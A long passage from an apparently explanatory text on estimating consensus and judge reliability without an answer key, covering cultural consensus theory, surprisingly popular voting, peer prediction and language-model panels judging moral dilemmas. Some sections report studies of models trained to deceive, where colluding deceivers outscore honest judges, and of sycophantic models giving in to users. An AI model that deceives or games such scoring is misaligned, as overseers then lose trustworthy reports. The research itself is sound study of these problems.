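The fitted competences are 0.36 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.12 for D. Any three students would have been enough to produce an estimate, but it would have been poor. The three-judge formula gives B a competence of 0.99 with A and C as the other two judges, 0.48 with C and D, and 0.42 with A and D. Fitting all six pairs together gives more weight to the large matches.

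Each informant's answers then get a weight of log[(1 + c)/(1 − c)], which is the usual log(p/(1 − p)) written in terms of competence. A's weight is 0.77, B's 3.04, C's 2.02 and D's 0.26, so B outvotes any two of the others, and all three together only just match B. This gives B too much influence, because B and C both scored 0.80 against the answer key after correction for guessing and should both have had a weight of 2.20. The weighted panel still got 37 of the 40 questions right. Romney and colleagues call this remarkable for a panel with two rather bad informants, although B and C each got 36 right alone.

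In the full sample of 41 students, estimated competence correlated at 0.93 with actual score, and the weighted answers were right on 39 of the 40 questions. On the other question, most students thought that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. In two class examinations, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89. All of these tests used factual questions, where students who know the answer have a reason to agree that comes from outside the group.

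The model needs few informants when they know the culture well. With an average competence of 0.7, nine informants are enough to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. That confidence depends on the model's assumptions, including that people who don't know an answer are equally likely to guess true or false. If two informants both tend to say "true" when unsure, they will match more often, and the basic model will attribute some of that agreement to knowledge. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the results with those from a version based on covariance, which removes this effect.

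### Checking that there is one shared view

Unlike a plain average, the model comes with a test of whether it should be used. If everyone shares one set of answers, each corrected match between two people is the product of their competences, so a single list of competences generates the table of matches. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the table's pattern one such list accounts for, starting with the list that accounts for the most. When the group shares one view, the first eigenvalue is large and the rest reflect little more than chance. By convention, researchers require the first to be at least three times the second. They also check for negative competences, which the theory doesn't allow. For the 41 students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five.

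Susan Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town which of 27 diseases are contagious and which need cold medicines. The answers about contagion passed the check, but the answers about medicines did not. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. The 24 informants had an average competence of 0.82, and the model classified every disease with near certainty.

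For hot and cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first. These informants shared no coherent version of the hot–cold distinction, which many writers had treated as a shared belief across Latin America. If Romney and colleagues had ignored the check, the model would still have produced an answer for every disease. They also ran the check on only the 12 informants with positive values, in case these formed a culture of their own, and it failed again.

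So a failed check doesn't by itself show that there are two answer keys. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* advises that if the ratio is below three, a researcher can assume the group has more than one correct cultural definition. That goes too far because, as the Guatemalan data show, the group may have no shared definition at all.

A group can also lack a shared view of social norms. For *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, Schuster, Brewis and colleagues (2019) asked 392 Palestinians whether 60 statements about women's empowerment and gender-based violence were true or false. They found no single shared view across the sample. Women as a whole had a shared view, as did some groups of women, such as those living in villages, but the men had none, however the researchers divided them. An answer key for the whole sample, or for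 the men alone, would have described a consensus that didn't exist.

Schuster and colleagues note that researchers don't treat the ratio of three as a strict cutoff. There is also no mathematical reason why a ratio of 3.1 should mean one culture and 2.9 several. A bigger problem is that a panel's ratio can be well above three even when the panel contains a group with different norms.

### How a minority comes to look incompetent

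Suppose 20 people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about what is acceptable. Sixteen belong to one community and four to another, and the same answer is correct under both communities' norms for 70% of the questions. Everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own community's norms.

Two people from the same community have a corrected match of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For two people from different communities, we multiply this by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because the two sets of norms agree on 70% of the questions and disagree on 30%, which gives 0.256. If we ignore chance variation and fit a single factor to the whole group, the sixteen people from one community get a competence of about 0.8 and the four from the other get about 0.4. The first eigenvalue is 5.25 times the second and every competence is positive, so the panel passes.

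The model has halved the minority's estimated competence because of where they live. Each of the four has a weight of about 0.85, compared with 2.20 for each member of the majority. The four would have lost a simple vote on the disputed questions anyway, so the weights don't change those verdicts. But a researcher who used the scores to pick the best informants, or to drop the worst, would remove people who have a reason to disagree.

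The check is better at detecting an even split. With ten people in each community and everything else the same, the ratio falls to 2.3 and the panel fails the check. If the two communities disagreed on most questions, the minority would have negative competences, which are also a warning sign. The hardest group to detect is a small one that shares most of the majority's norms, as many moral minorities do.

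Researchers can tell such a group from people who know little, whose guesses match only by luck. In the example, the model predicts a corrected match of 0.16 for two minority members with estimated competences of 0.4, but their actual one is 0.64. Researchers can therefore subtract the predicted agreement from the observed agreement and look for a pattern in what remains. *What makes partnerships work?* used this test on a survey with a borderline ratio of 2.96. What remained still had a correlation of 0.75 with the original agreement, which suggested that subgroups held their own beliefs within an overall consensus.

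### Models with several answer keys

Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended the true-or-false model to several answer keys in 2012. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers on a sliding scale. Their model places each person in one group, and it estimates the groups, each group's answers and each person's competence within their own group. It rests on a formula much like the one in the example above:

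correlation between two people = (first person's correlation with their group's answers) × (second person's correlation with theirs) × (correlation between the two sets of answers).

When everyone shares one answer key, the last term is 1 and the formula reduces to the product of the two people's competences. When there are several keys, a low last term can explain a low correlation between two people, even if both are competent.

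In one study, 66 people rated how important 30 habits were for good health. The chosen model put 39 people in one group, 14 in a second and 13 in a third. The largest group cared much less than the other two about avoiding genetically modified food or periodically "detoxifying" the body. The group of 14 was the most opposed to animal products, while the group of 13 favoured them. A model with a single answer key for everyone would have rated both smaller groups as worse informants about healthy living, though neither was simply a less informed version of the majority.

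The number of keys is partly the researcher's decision. Anders and colleagues fit the model with one key, then two, and so on, and compare the eigenvalues of the real data with those of data simulated from each fitted model. In the health study, the one-key model clearly failed. The two-key and three-key models had close scores, 9,001 and 8,996, on a measure that balances fit against complexity, where lower is better. Anders and colleagues chose three keys after further checks. They also warn that a second culture may not produce a large eigenvalue of its own if the culture is small or its answers closely resemble the majority's.

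Putting each person in exactly one group is also a simplification. Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues point out in *When there is more than one answer key* that people pick up cultural knowledge from personal experience, informal learning and schooling, so one person may draw on several models at once.

In simulations, the model of Anders and colleagues could recover groups with as few as six members when there were 30 questions, but it can't recognise a group of one, because a lone dissenter has nobody to agree with. This matters for small panels. When one of Madur's language models stands alone, we can't tell from the pattern of agreement whether it is careless or has a different moral view. Boster's method of asking the same questions again helps a little, because a careless judge's answers will tend to vary and a dissenter's will not. However, a consistently biased judge would pass too.

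### Careless annotators and dissenting groups

The same difficulty arises when researchers pay many people to label texts as, say, polite or offensive. Some annotators click through without reading, while others read carefully but disagree with the majority because of their background. MACE, a widely used program for estimating annotators' competence, assumes that each text has one correct label, so it can't separate these two groups.

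*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each text a separate correct label for each group of annotators. With probability θⱼ, annotator j pays attention and gives their own group's label. Otherwise they pick a label by habit, regardless of the text. The model estimates θⱼ and the groups' labels together. Disagreeing with their own group therefore lowers an annotator's estimated θⱼ, but belonging to a group that disagrees with the majority does not. Unlike the model of Anders and colleagues, NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as an input.

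To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Five annotators labelled each of 500 items, choosing between two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of carelessness from zero to 25%. NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG recovered the majority's labels about as well as the older methods. On the minority's labels, the older methods got steadily worse as the groups disagreed more, while NUTMEG stayed mostly accurate.

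The correlations were similar in the two groups, but this doesn't show that MACE treats them equally. A correlation measures whether the program ranks people correctly within a group, and it would not change if MACE rated every member of the minority lower by the same amount.

The minority's labels are harder to recover because there is less evidence for them. With five annotators per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items have no minority annotator. NUTMEG fills these gaps with an average from other items where the majority gave the same label.

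A second simulation tested how much data a small group needs. The groups disagreed on 20% of the items, and annotators were careless 10% of the time. With a minority of 30%, five annotators per item were enough to get 92% of the minority's labels right. With a minority of 10%, even 15 annotators per item were too few to reach 92%. Copying the majority's correct labels would have scored 80%, so much of the 92% comes from items on which the groups agreed. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just collecting more labels overall.

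Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues took ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouped the annotators by gender, age, race or education, and trained language models to predict how each group would label new texts. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the results didn't differ significantly. After reading the texts, the researchers concluded that the disagreement about offensiveness didn't correspond to demographic groups. For instance, some annotators objected to an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word, and others excused an unkind one because it seemed sarcastic.

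That result points to the method's main weakness, which is that it depends on choosing the right groups. If a researcher groups people by age when the real division is between religious and secular people, a dissenting believer still looks careless. Using more, smaller groups doesn't solve this, because if every unusual annotator had a separate group, nobody could count as careless. Someone has to decide which disagreements deserve their own answer key, and on moral questions this is close to deciding which moral outlooks to take seriously.

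### Knowing a culture's norms and being right

Cultural consensus theory is meant to measure how well people know what their group believes, not whether those beliefs are true or the group's norms are good. If the students' question about Spartacus had been about what students think, "Burton" would have been the correct answer.

For *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* (2009), Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues asked women and birth attendants in rural Bangladesh 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after birth, a leading cause of maternal death. The model fitted the answers of 135 local women and traditional birth attendants well, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.5. Among the local women, 84% said evil spirits cause life-threatening bleeding, as did 78% of the traditional attendants. None of the 14 doctors, nurses and other trained attendants said so. The informants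 also agreed that the family should go to a traditional healer when spirits are the cause, and few thought it should go to a doctor.

Sibley and colleagues wanted to know what people believed so that they could design better health advice, and for that purpose the answer that involved spirits was the right one. They left the trained attendants out of the model. The panel would probably still have passed the check with the attendants included, because they made up only 9% of the informants and differed significantly from the local women on just 20 of the 234 questions. The model would then have rated the attendants as fairly competent informants but marked their answers about the spirits wrong.

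Moral questions have no outside standard, as medical ones do, so it is easier to mistake the group's view for the right one. In another early application, Weller, Romney and a colleague used people's closeness to the shared view of acceptable discipline to predict which families used corporal punishment. Success at that kind of prediction is evidence that the scores measure something real about the culture, but not evidence about whether parents should hit their children.

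Even as a measure of cultural knowledge, competence can be misleading when the questions are moral. The model estimates what people know from their answers, which works only if those who know the culture's answer give it. An abolitionist in a slaveholding town may know exactly what the neighbours think and reject it. Asked whether an owner may whip a slave, the abolitionist says no, which lowers their competence score just as ignorance of local norms would. To find out what the abolitionist knows, the researcher would also have to ask how the neighbours will answer.

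## The capital of Pennsylvania: using people's predictions of what others will say

Asking people to predict one another's answers can help find a correct answer that most of them miss. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than the group predicted. This rule works on a single question, without any record of how the judges answered others.

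The main example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in the experiment accepted it, probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know that probably also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they can predict that others will make the mistake. People who have never heard of Harrisburg have little reason to expect disagreement.

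In a simplified version, two thirds of a large group say "yes". The "yes" voters expect 86% of the group to say "yes", while the "no" voters expect 71%. The average prediction is 81%, well above the actual 67%. "No" gets 33% of the votes, more than the predicted 19%, so the rule picks "no".

Weighting the votes by confidence would not have worked. Prelec and colleagues compare the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. In their model, the two questions produce the same votes and confidence, and only people's predictions of how others will vote differ.

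| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Weighting votes by confidence gives yes on both questions, and choosing the more confident side gives no on both. Prelec and colleagues prove that votes and confidence alone can't identify the correct answer, even with infinitely many ideal respondents.

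### Why the group underestimates the correct answer

The proof that the rule works compares two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital and 67% of people say yes. In the other world it is the capital, and 95% would say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they are in. After taking their own evidence into account, yes voters think there is a two-thirds chance that Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict

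2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% ≈ 86%.

No voters put that chance at only one sixth, and predict

1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 67% ≈ 71%.

Both predictions mix the actual 67% with the higher figure from the other world, so their average must be above 67%. The same reasoning applies to any question with two answers. People vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, so an answer gets more votes in a world where it is correct than in one where it isn't. Their predictions mix the vote shares from the two worlds and therefore underestimate the share for the correct answer.

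This argument assumes a very large group whose members get their evidence independently and reason perfectly from it. They must also agree on how likely each world was to begin with and on how people would vote in each. Some departures from these assumptions do little harm. For example, if everyone predicts the vote in the world they think more likely, the average prediction for Philadelphia is 86% and "no" still wins. But people who find the task too hard and predict an even split pull the result towards the majority's answer.

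### Scoring individual judges

Prelec had already used predictions in 2004 to score individual respondents, in a method known as the Bayesian truth serum. Its original purpose was to get honest answers where nobody can know the objective truth, and Lehmann (2024) reviews the many similar mechanisms that economists have proposed since. A judge who gives answer a gets the score

log(xₐ / ȳₐ) + Σₖ xₖ log(yₖ / xₖ).

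Here xₖ is the share of the group that gave answer k, yₖ is the share this judge predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. The first term is the information score, which is positive if the judge's answer is more common than the group predicted on average. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

In the Philadelphia example, the geometric means of the predicted vote shares are 81% for yes and 18% for no. The information score is log(0.67/0.81) = −0.19 for yes voters and log(0.33/0.18) = 0.62 for no voters. The no voters also predict the votes more accurately, and the total scores are −0.31 for yes voters and 0.61 for no voters.

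The gap between these totals is 0.92, the natural logarithm of 2.5. The no voters give the correct answer a probability of 5/6, which is 2.5 times the 1/3 that the yes voters give it. With ideal respondents and a large group, the difference between two judges' scores always equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give the correct answer. Adding up scores over many questions therefore ranks the judges by how much probability they gave to the correct answers, as scoring them with an answer key would. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) develops a related way to infer expertise over several questions, and reports more accurate group answers on art prices and skin lesions.

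The scoring also gives people a reason to be honest. People tend to treat their own answer as evidence about everyone else's. The no voters expect 29% of the group to say no, while the yes voters expect only 14%. Each judge therefore believes that others underestimate how common the judge's own answer is, and the information score rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If everyone else is honest, no judge in a large group can expect to gain by lying. People with unpopular opinions then have no reason to hide them, though they might have one if the score rewarded agreement.

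### Experiments with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on four kinds of question:

- Three groups of 32 to 51 people, mostly students, judged 50 statements naming the largest city in each US state as its capital.
- 39 online workers answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions.
- 25 dermatologists classified pictures of 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions had been biopsied, so the researchers knew the answers.
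- 20 art professionals and 20 graduate students judged whether each of 90 artworks would sell for more than $30,000.

Across all the studies, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions where people had also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the side with the higher average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. After correction for chance, the rule was the most accurate method in every study.

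Errors fell by 48% on the state capitals but by only 14% on the trivia. The state capitals suited the rule unusually well because every statement named the state's largest city, which people predictably mistook for the capital. For the trivia, the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong about half the time, which left plenty of errors to correct. But people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so the rule seldom overturned the majority.

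On the art prices, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a bias that voting made worse. Expensive works are rare, so people who don't recognise a picture reasonably guess that it is cheap. The vote counts this shared background knowledge once for each of them. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

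PsyPost reported that Seung called the method elitist because it looks for people with expert knowledge, but also democratic because it doesn't assume who they are. Like any vote, it is limited by the evidence available to the group.

### Insight, or a minority that knows it is a minority?

Prelec and colleagues suggest using their rule for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as those about artistic merit and legal disputes. Moral questions seem like a natural extension, and the rule might favor the answer of the abolitionist, whom the other methods rate as incompetent.

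Suppose 10 people in a slaveholding town of 100 say that an owner may not whip a slave. They know how few they are and predict that 90% of the town will say the owner may. The other 90 people assume that nearly everyone agrees with them and predict 97%. The average prediction is 96.3%, which leaves 3.7% for the minority's answer. That answer wins because it gets 10% of the votes, more than predicted.

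Now suppose the newspapers have been full of warnings about abolitionists, and the 90 predict that only 80% will agree with them. The average prediction falls to 81%, below the actual 90%, so the rule selects the answer that the owner may whip the slave. The verdict changed only because people noticed the minority more, not because anyone changed their mind or learned anything about whipping.

Other overlooked minorities benefit in the same way. If a tenth of a country objects to marriage between people of different races and knows that it is a tenth, while everyone else thinks such views have died out, the objection is the surprisingly popular answer. A moral verdict's surprising popularity shows that people underestimated how many share it. It is evidence that the verdict is right only if the rest of the argument about the two worlds also holds.

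For Philadelphia, that argument is plausible. If the city were the capital, far fewer people would say no, and everyone can roughly agree on this. Applying the argument to a moral question means assuming that fewer people would condemn whipping if it were permissible. A moral realist might accept this because they think careful reflection tends to lead people towards moral truth. But the two sides would also need to agree on how the town would vote if whipping were wrong and how it would vote if whipping were permissible. An abolitionist who thinks the neighbours are defending their income would expect them to vote the same way in both cases.

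People may also predict how others will answer moral questions without thinking about which answer is correct. They know their neighbours' religion and politics, and they may have seen opinion polls. If everyone knows the poll results, the predictions match the votes, so no answer is more popular than predicted. Any small remaining difference could be chance.

In the Philadelphia case, the informed minority can also explain why others choose Philadelphia, while the majority can't explain why anyone would choose Harrisburg. In a moral dispute, each side usually has an explanation for the other's view, such as prejudice, self-interest or sentimentality. A minority may then predict others' answers better only because its members hear the majority's opinion every day, while the majority seldom hears theirs.

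The rule is more promising when a moral disagreement depends on a fact. If most people approve of giving a child a certain medicine, but a few know it is dangerous, those few can predict the majority's mistake, just as people who know that Harrisburg is the capital can. The footbridge disagreement doesn't depend on such a fact.

The surprisingly popular rule is the wrong tool when the group's shared view is itself the right answer, because it could reject the opinion the researcher wants to find. The Bayesian truth serum can still help in that case by encouraging people to admit what they really think.

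Small panels raise a further problem because each vote is a large share of the total. When Gemini alone among Madur's five models approved of pushing the stranger, its vote was 20% of the total. Its answer would have won if the five models' predictions for that answer had averaged 15%, and lost if they had averaged 25%. Small panels are also easier to manipulate. A judge who wants an option to win can dishonestly predict that few will choose it. Changing one prediction from 90% to 0% lowers the average by 0.9 percentage points on a panel of a hundred judges, but by 18 on a panel of five. Prelec and colleagues recommend the truth serum as a safeguard because it penalises inaccurate predictions.

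### Surprisingly popular voting with language models

The rule helps a panel of language models only if some of them answer correctly and predict that the others will answer incorrectly. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this with five open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The questions covered reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question, and separately predicted what percentage of language models would answer yes.

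None of the five ways of combining answers, including the surprisingly popular rule and majority voting, consistently improved on a single answer. On questions about future events, all five did about as well as chance. The models were much better at predicting how the group would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. The surprisingly popular rule depends on both abilities, because accurate vote predictions don't help if none of the models can identify the right answer.

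Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried the rule on repeated answers from a single model. On 100 reading questions, it changed each model's accuracy by −1.1 to +2.2 percentage points compared with a majority vote, well within the margins of error.

The results for expert knowledge are harder to interpret. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, reversing the rule's choice gave the right answer 80% of the time, so the rule itself was wrong on most of them. But the paper's appendix lists this exam as a success for the rule, perhaps because the models did even worse without it, with accuracy as low as 5.7%. There are too few questions to be confident that the rule either failed or helped. The five models are also well behind today's best, which may be better at predicting when others will be wrong.

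A correct answer from at least one model doesn't show that a well-informed minority exists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The gap between 98.4% and 84.3% may not reflect knowledge that voting discards, because 15 models guessing independently among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time. The rule needs dissenters who know enough to predict other models' mistakes, which lucky guessers can't do.

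In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a theoretical reason for the surprisingly popular rule's poor results. They calculated from past answers how often each model gives an answer when another model does, instead of asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with two options and four judges whose accuracies ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%.

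Picking the answer that gets more votes than predicted can fail, as the paper's example with four judges shows. Two judges are always right and the other two toss coins. Suppose the two good judges say A and the two coin-tossers say B. The good judges always agree, so each one's vote is easy to predict from the other's. The predicted totals are 2.33 votes for A and 1.67 for B, but each gets 2, so the rule picks B. Discounting predictable votes helps when they come from a common mistake, but here they come from the most reliable judges.

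This result doesn't rule out the original method. Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer labels and calculate their predictions from the whole set of questions. Those predictions therefore can't show that a particular question has a tempting wrong answer, whereas the no voters' predictions in the Philadelphia example do.

Ai and colleagues then reverse the calculation, predicting each vote as if the other judges had given the opposite answer. In the simulation, this method was right 90.5% of the time. They also use the pattern of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy and assign weights, much as the three-judge formula does. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, four models weighted this way got 90.4% right, compared with 89.3% for a majority vote and 91.0% for the best single model. On the questions where at least two of the four chose the same wrong option, the weighted panel was right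 only 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the majority vote.

### Peer prediction as a test and a training signal

The truth serum belongs to a wider family of methods known as peer prediction, which score an answer by its relation to other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version in which the judges don't have to predict anything. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one judge's answer is, first without help and then after reading another judge's answer. The second judge's score is

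log P(first judge's answer, given the second's) − log P(first judge's answer).

If reading the second judge's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 30%, the second judge scores log 3, or 1.10. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict other answers and misleading ones don't. Even a weak expert can be useful. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then used an expert with only 135 million parameters to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The larger model recovered most of its lost accuracy.

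The scores were much less informative in some subjects than in others. Across topics in mathematics, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, and for general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that judges' background assumptions differ more outside science and mathematics. Their theory can allow for such differences if the panel is large and diverse, but a panel of five language models judging moral questions is neither large nor diverse.

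The method can also score deceptive judges above honest ones if enough of them deceive. Qiu and colleagues used four copies of one model and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies mostly still scored better, though results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. Judges who sincerely share a moral bias could benefit in the same way, because their answers also help to predict one another.

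Methods based on surprise have given some encouraging results in making a single model more truthful. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites earlier work by Goel, who found that surprisingly likely responses were more truthful on the TruthfulQA benchmark. The paper itself uses the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to give in to users. The model answers a true-or-false question several times while a user presses for one answer, each time also predicting how its other attempts will turn out. Training rewards the responses with the highest truth-serum scores, without using the correct answers.

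After this training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Removing the prediction score from the reward eliminated the improvement. But a different peer-prediction method that rewards rare answers without asking for predictions also worked. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the improvement comes from rewarding surprise.

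They stress that the reward draws out the model's own belief, which may not be the correct answer. On factual questions that the model mostly gets right, holding on to its belief makes it more accurate. On a moral question, the same training might stop it from siding with whoever tells the story, but it would preserve any bias the model had before the user spoke.

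## Language models judging 42,501 everyday dilemmas

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025, revised February 2026), Chenchen Yuan and four colleagues applied expectation–maximization (EM), the procedure that Dawid and Skene used on the anaesthetists' grades, to moral judgments by language models. They weighted the models by reliability without an answer key, then retrained a model if its judgments were far from the result. The models date from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Moonshot-v1 and several small versions of Llama. Current models are far stronger, so the individual scores are out of date, but the method would apply in the same way to newer models.

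### From a Reddit post to a score

The dilemmas come from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, collected posts from 2013 to 2020 and kept 108,307 of them. Yuan and colleagues used 42,501. In one dilemma, the narrator takes a woman to a nice restaurant, planning to pay. During the meal, she says she sees the narrator as a friend. When the bill comes, the narrator offers to pay only for their own food, and her card doesn't work.

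The original posts averaged 449 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some had more than 7,000. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini shorten each one to at most 150, cutting a typical post by about two thirds, to save computing costs and remove the narrators' emotional slant. But GPT-4o-mini was also one of the judges, and a model may favour text in its own style. To avoid this, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote their dilemmas with a separate model that they kept off the panel. They also found that small edits, such as removing one sentence, changed only 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were simply asked again. Cutting two thirds of a story is a much bigger edit, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test how many verdicts it changed.

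Each judge then scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (moral) under five headings, which Yuan and colleagues call moral theories:

- Justice: does the behaviour treat everyone equally and give people what they deserve?
- Virtue: is it how a virtuous person would act?
- Deontology: do moral rules require, permit or forbid it?
- Utilitarianism: does it bring the greatest total benefit to the greatest number of people?
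- Commonsense: would most people intuitively accept it?

The prompt is ambiguous about what the scores mean. Yuan and colleagues told the model that it represents "a wide range of people's thoughts" and asked how likely the public is to see the behaviour as moral. On that reading, the scores are predictions of public opinion, and a survey of the public could provide an answer key. Every post in the collection also has a verdict from the forum, a partial answer key that Yuan and colleagues didn't use. It would have been a useful check on the commonsense scores, even though it is only the judgment in the highest-scoring comment after 18 hours and the forum's users aren't a cross-section of the public.

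### A hidden label behind the scores

The model assumes that each behaviour has a hidden label under each theory, either acceptable or unacceptable. If the behaviour is acceptable, judge m's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ₁(m) and spread σ₁(m). If it is unacceptable, they follow another with mean μ₀(m) and spread σ₀(m). Both curves are truncated normal distributions, which means they are cut off at 0 and 1 and rescaled so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Each judge's four numbers are the same for all five theories.

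The expectation step calculates the probability γ that a behaviour is acceptable. Write f₁ₘ and f₀ₘ for the heights of judge m's two curves at the score that the judge gave. Then

γ = Πₘ f₁ₘ / (Πₘ f₁ₘ + Πₘ f₀ₘ).

The formula multiplies the judges' contributions, which assumes, as the Dawid–Skene model does, that judges err independently. It also gives both labels a prior probability of 0.5. Dawid and Skene estimated the corresponding probabilities, the share of patients in each grade, from the data, but Yuan and colleagues fix them in advance to avoid building in an opinion about how often people behave acceptably.

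The maximization step re-estimates the curves. Ignoring the small effect of the cut-offs, judge m's new mean for acceptable behaviour is

μ₁(m) = Σᵢ γᵢ aₘᵢ / Σᵢ γᵢ,

where aₘᵢ is the judge's score on item i. This is the judge's average score, counting each item in proportion to the probability that it is acceptable. The spread is the standard deviation with the same weights, and the numbers for unacceptable behaviour use 1 − γ instead of γ.

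The starting values for every judge's mean score are 0.2 for unacceptable behaviour and 0.8 for acceptable behaviour, with spreads of 0.1. These values introduce the competent-majority assumption, because they start every judge with higher scores for better behaviour.

The table shows the fitted values for a panel of four. The last two columns are calculated from those values and give the factor by which a single score multiplies the odds that the behaviour is acceptable.

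| Judge | Acceptable: mean (spread) | Unacceptable: mean (spread) | Effect of a score of 0.5 | Effect of a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.658 (0.129) | 0.418 (0.140) | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.546 (0.147) | 0.274 (0.159) | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.571 (0.143) | 0.373 (0.127) | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.529 (0.158) | 0.401 (0.135) | 1.1 | 2.3 |

GPT-3.5 tends to give low scores, so a 0.6 from it is strong evidence that the behaviour is acceptable. GPT-4o-mini tends to score higher, so its 0.5 counts slightly against the narrator. Correcting for these tendencies is an advantage over taking a plain average.

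A judge's reliability weight is roughly (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ², the gap between its two means divided by the square of its spread. This is how quickly the log-odds change as the judge's score rises. The weight is about 13 for GPT-4o-mini, 12 for GPT-3.5, 11 for Claude and 6 for Llama2-13B. Llama2-13B has about half the influence of the others because it gives similar scores to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

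The multiplication also turns weak opinions into strong ones. If all four judges give a score of 0.6, the odds are 2.3 × 7.9 × 4.3 × 2.3, or about 180 to 1, and the consensus gives a probability of more than 99% that the behaviour is acceptable. That confidence depends on the four models having reached their scores independently, but they learned from much of the same text, which may well have included the forum itself. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a study of more recent posts from the same forum, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the posts to remove traces of their origin, then kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum.

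### Agreement with the consensus

Yuan and colleagues turn the probabilities into verdicts by calling a behaviour acceptable if γ is above 0.5. They do the same with each judge's own scores and then measure how well the judge's verdicts match the consensus. Their measure, F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the behaviours a judge approves of that the consensus approves of too. Recall is the share of the behaviours approved by the consensus that the judge also approves of. Then

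F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 as a percentage. The last row is for an artificial judge that scores every behaviour 0 or 1 at random. Yuan and colleagues added it to the panel later.

| Judge | Justice | Virtue | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.7 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.8 | 67.6 | 74.5 | 78.2 | 60.4 |
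| GPT-3.5 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 75.3 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 45.1 |
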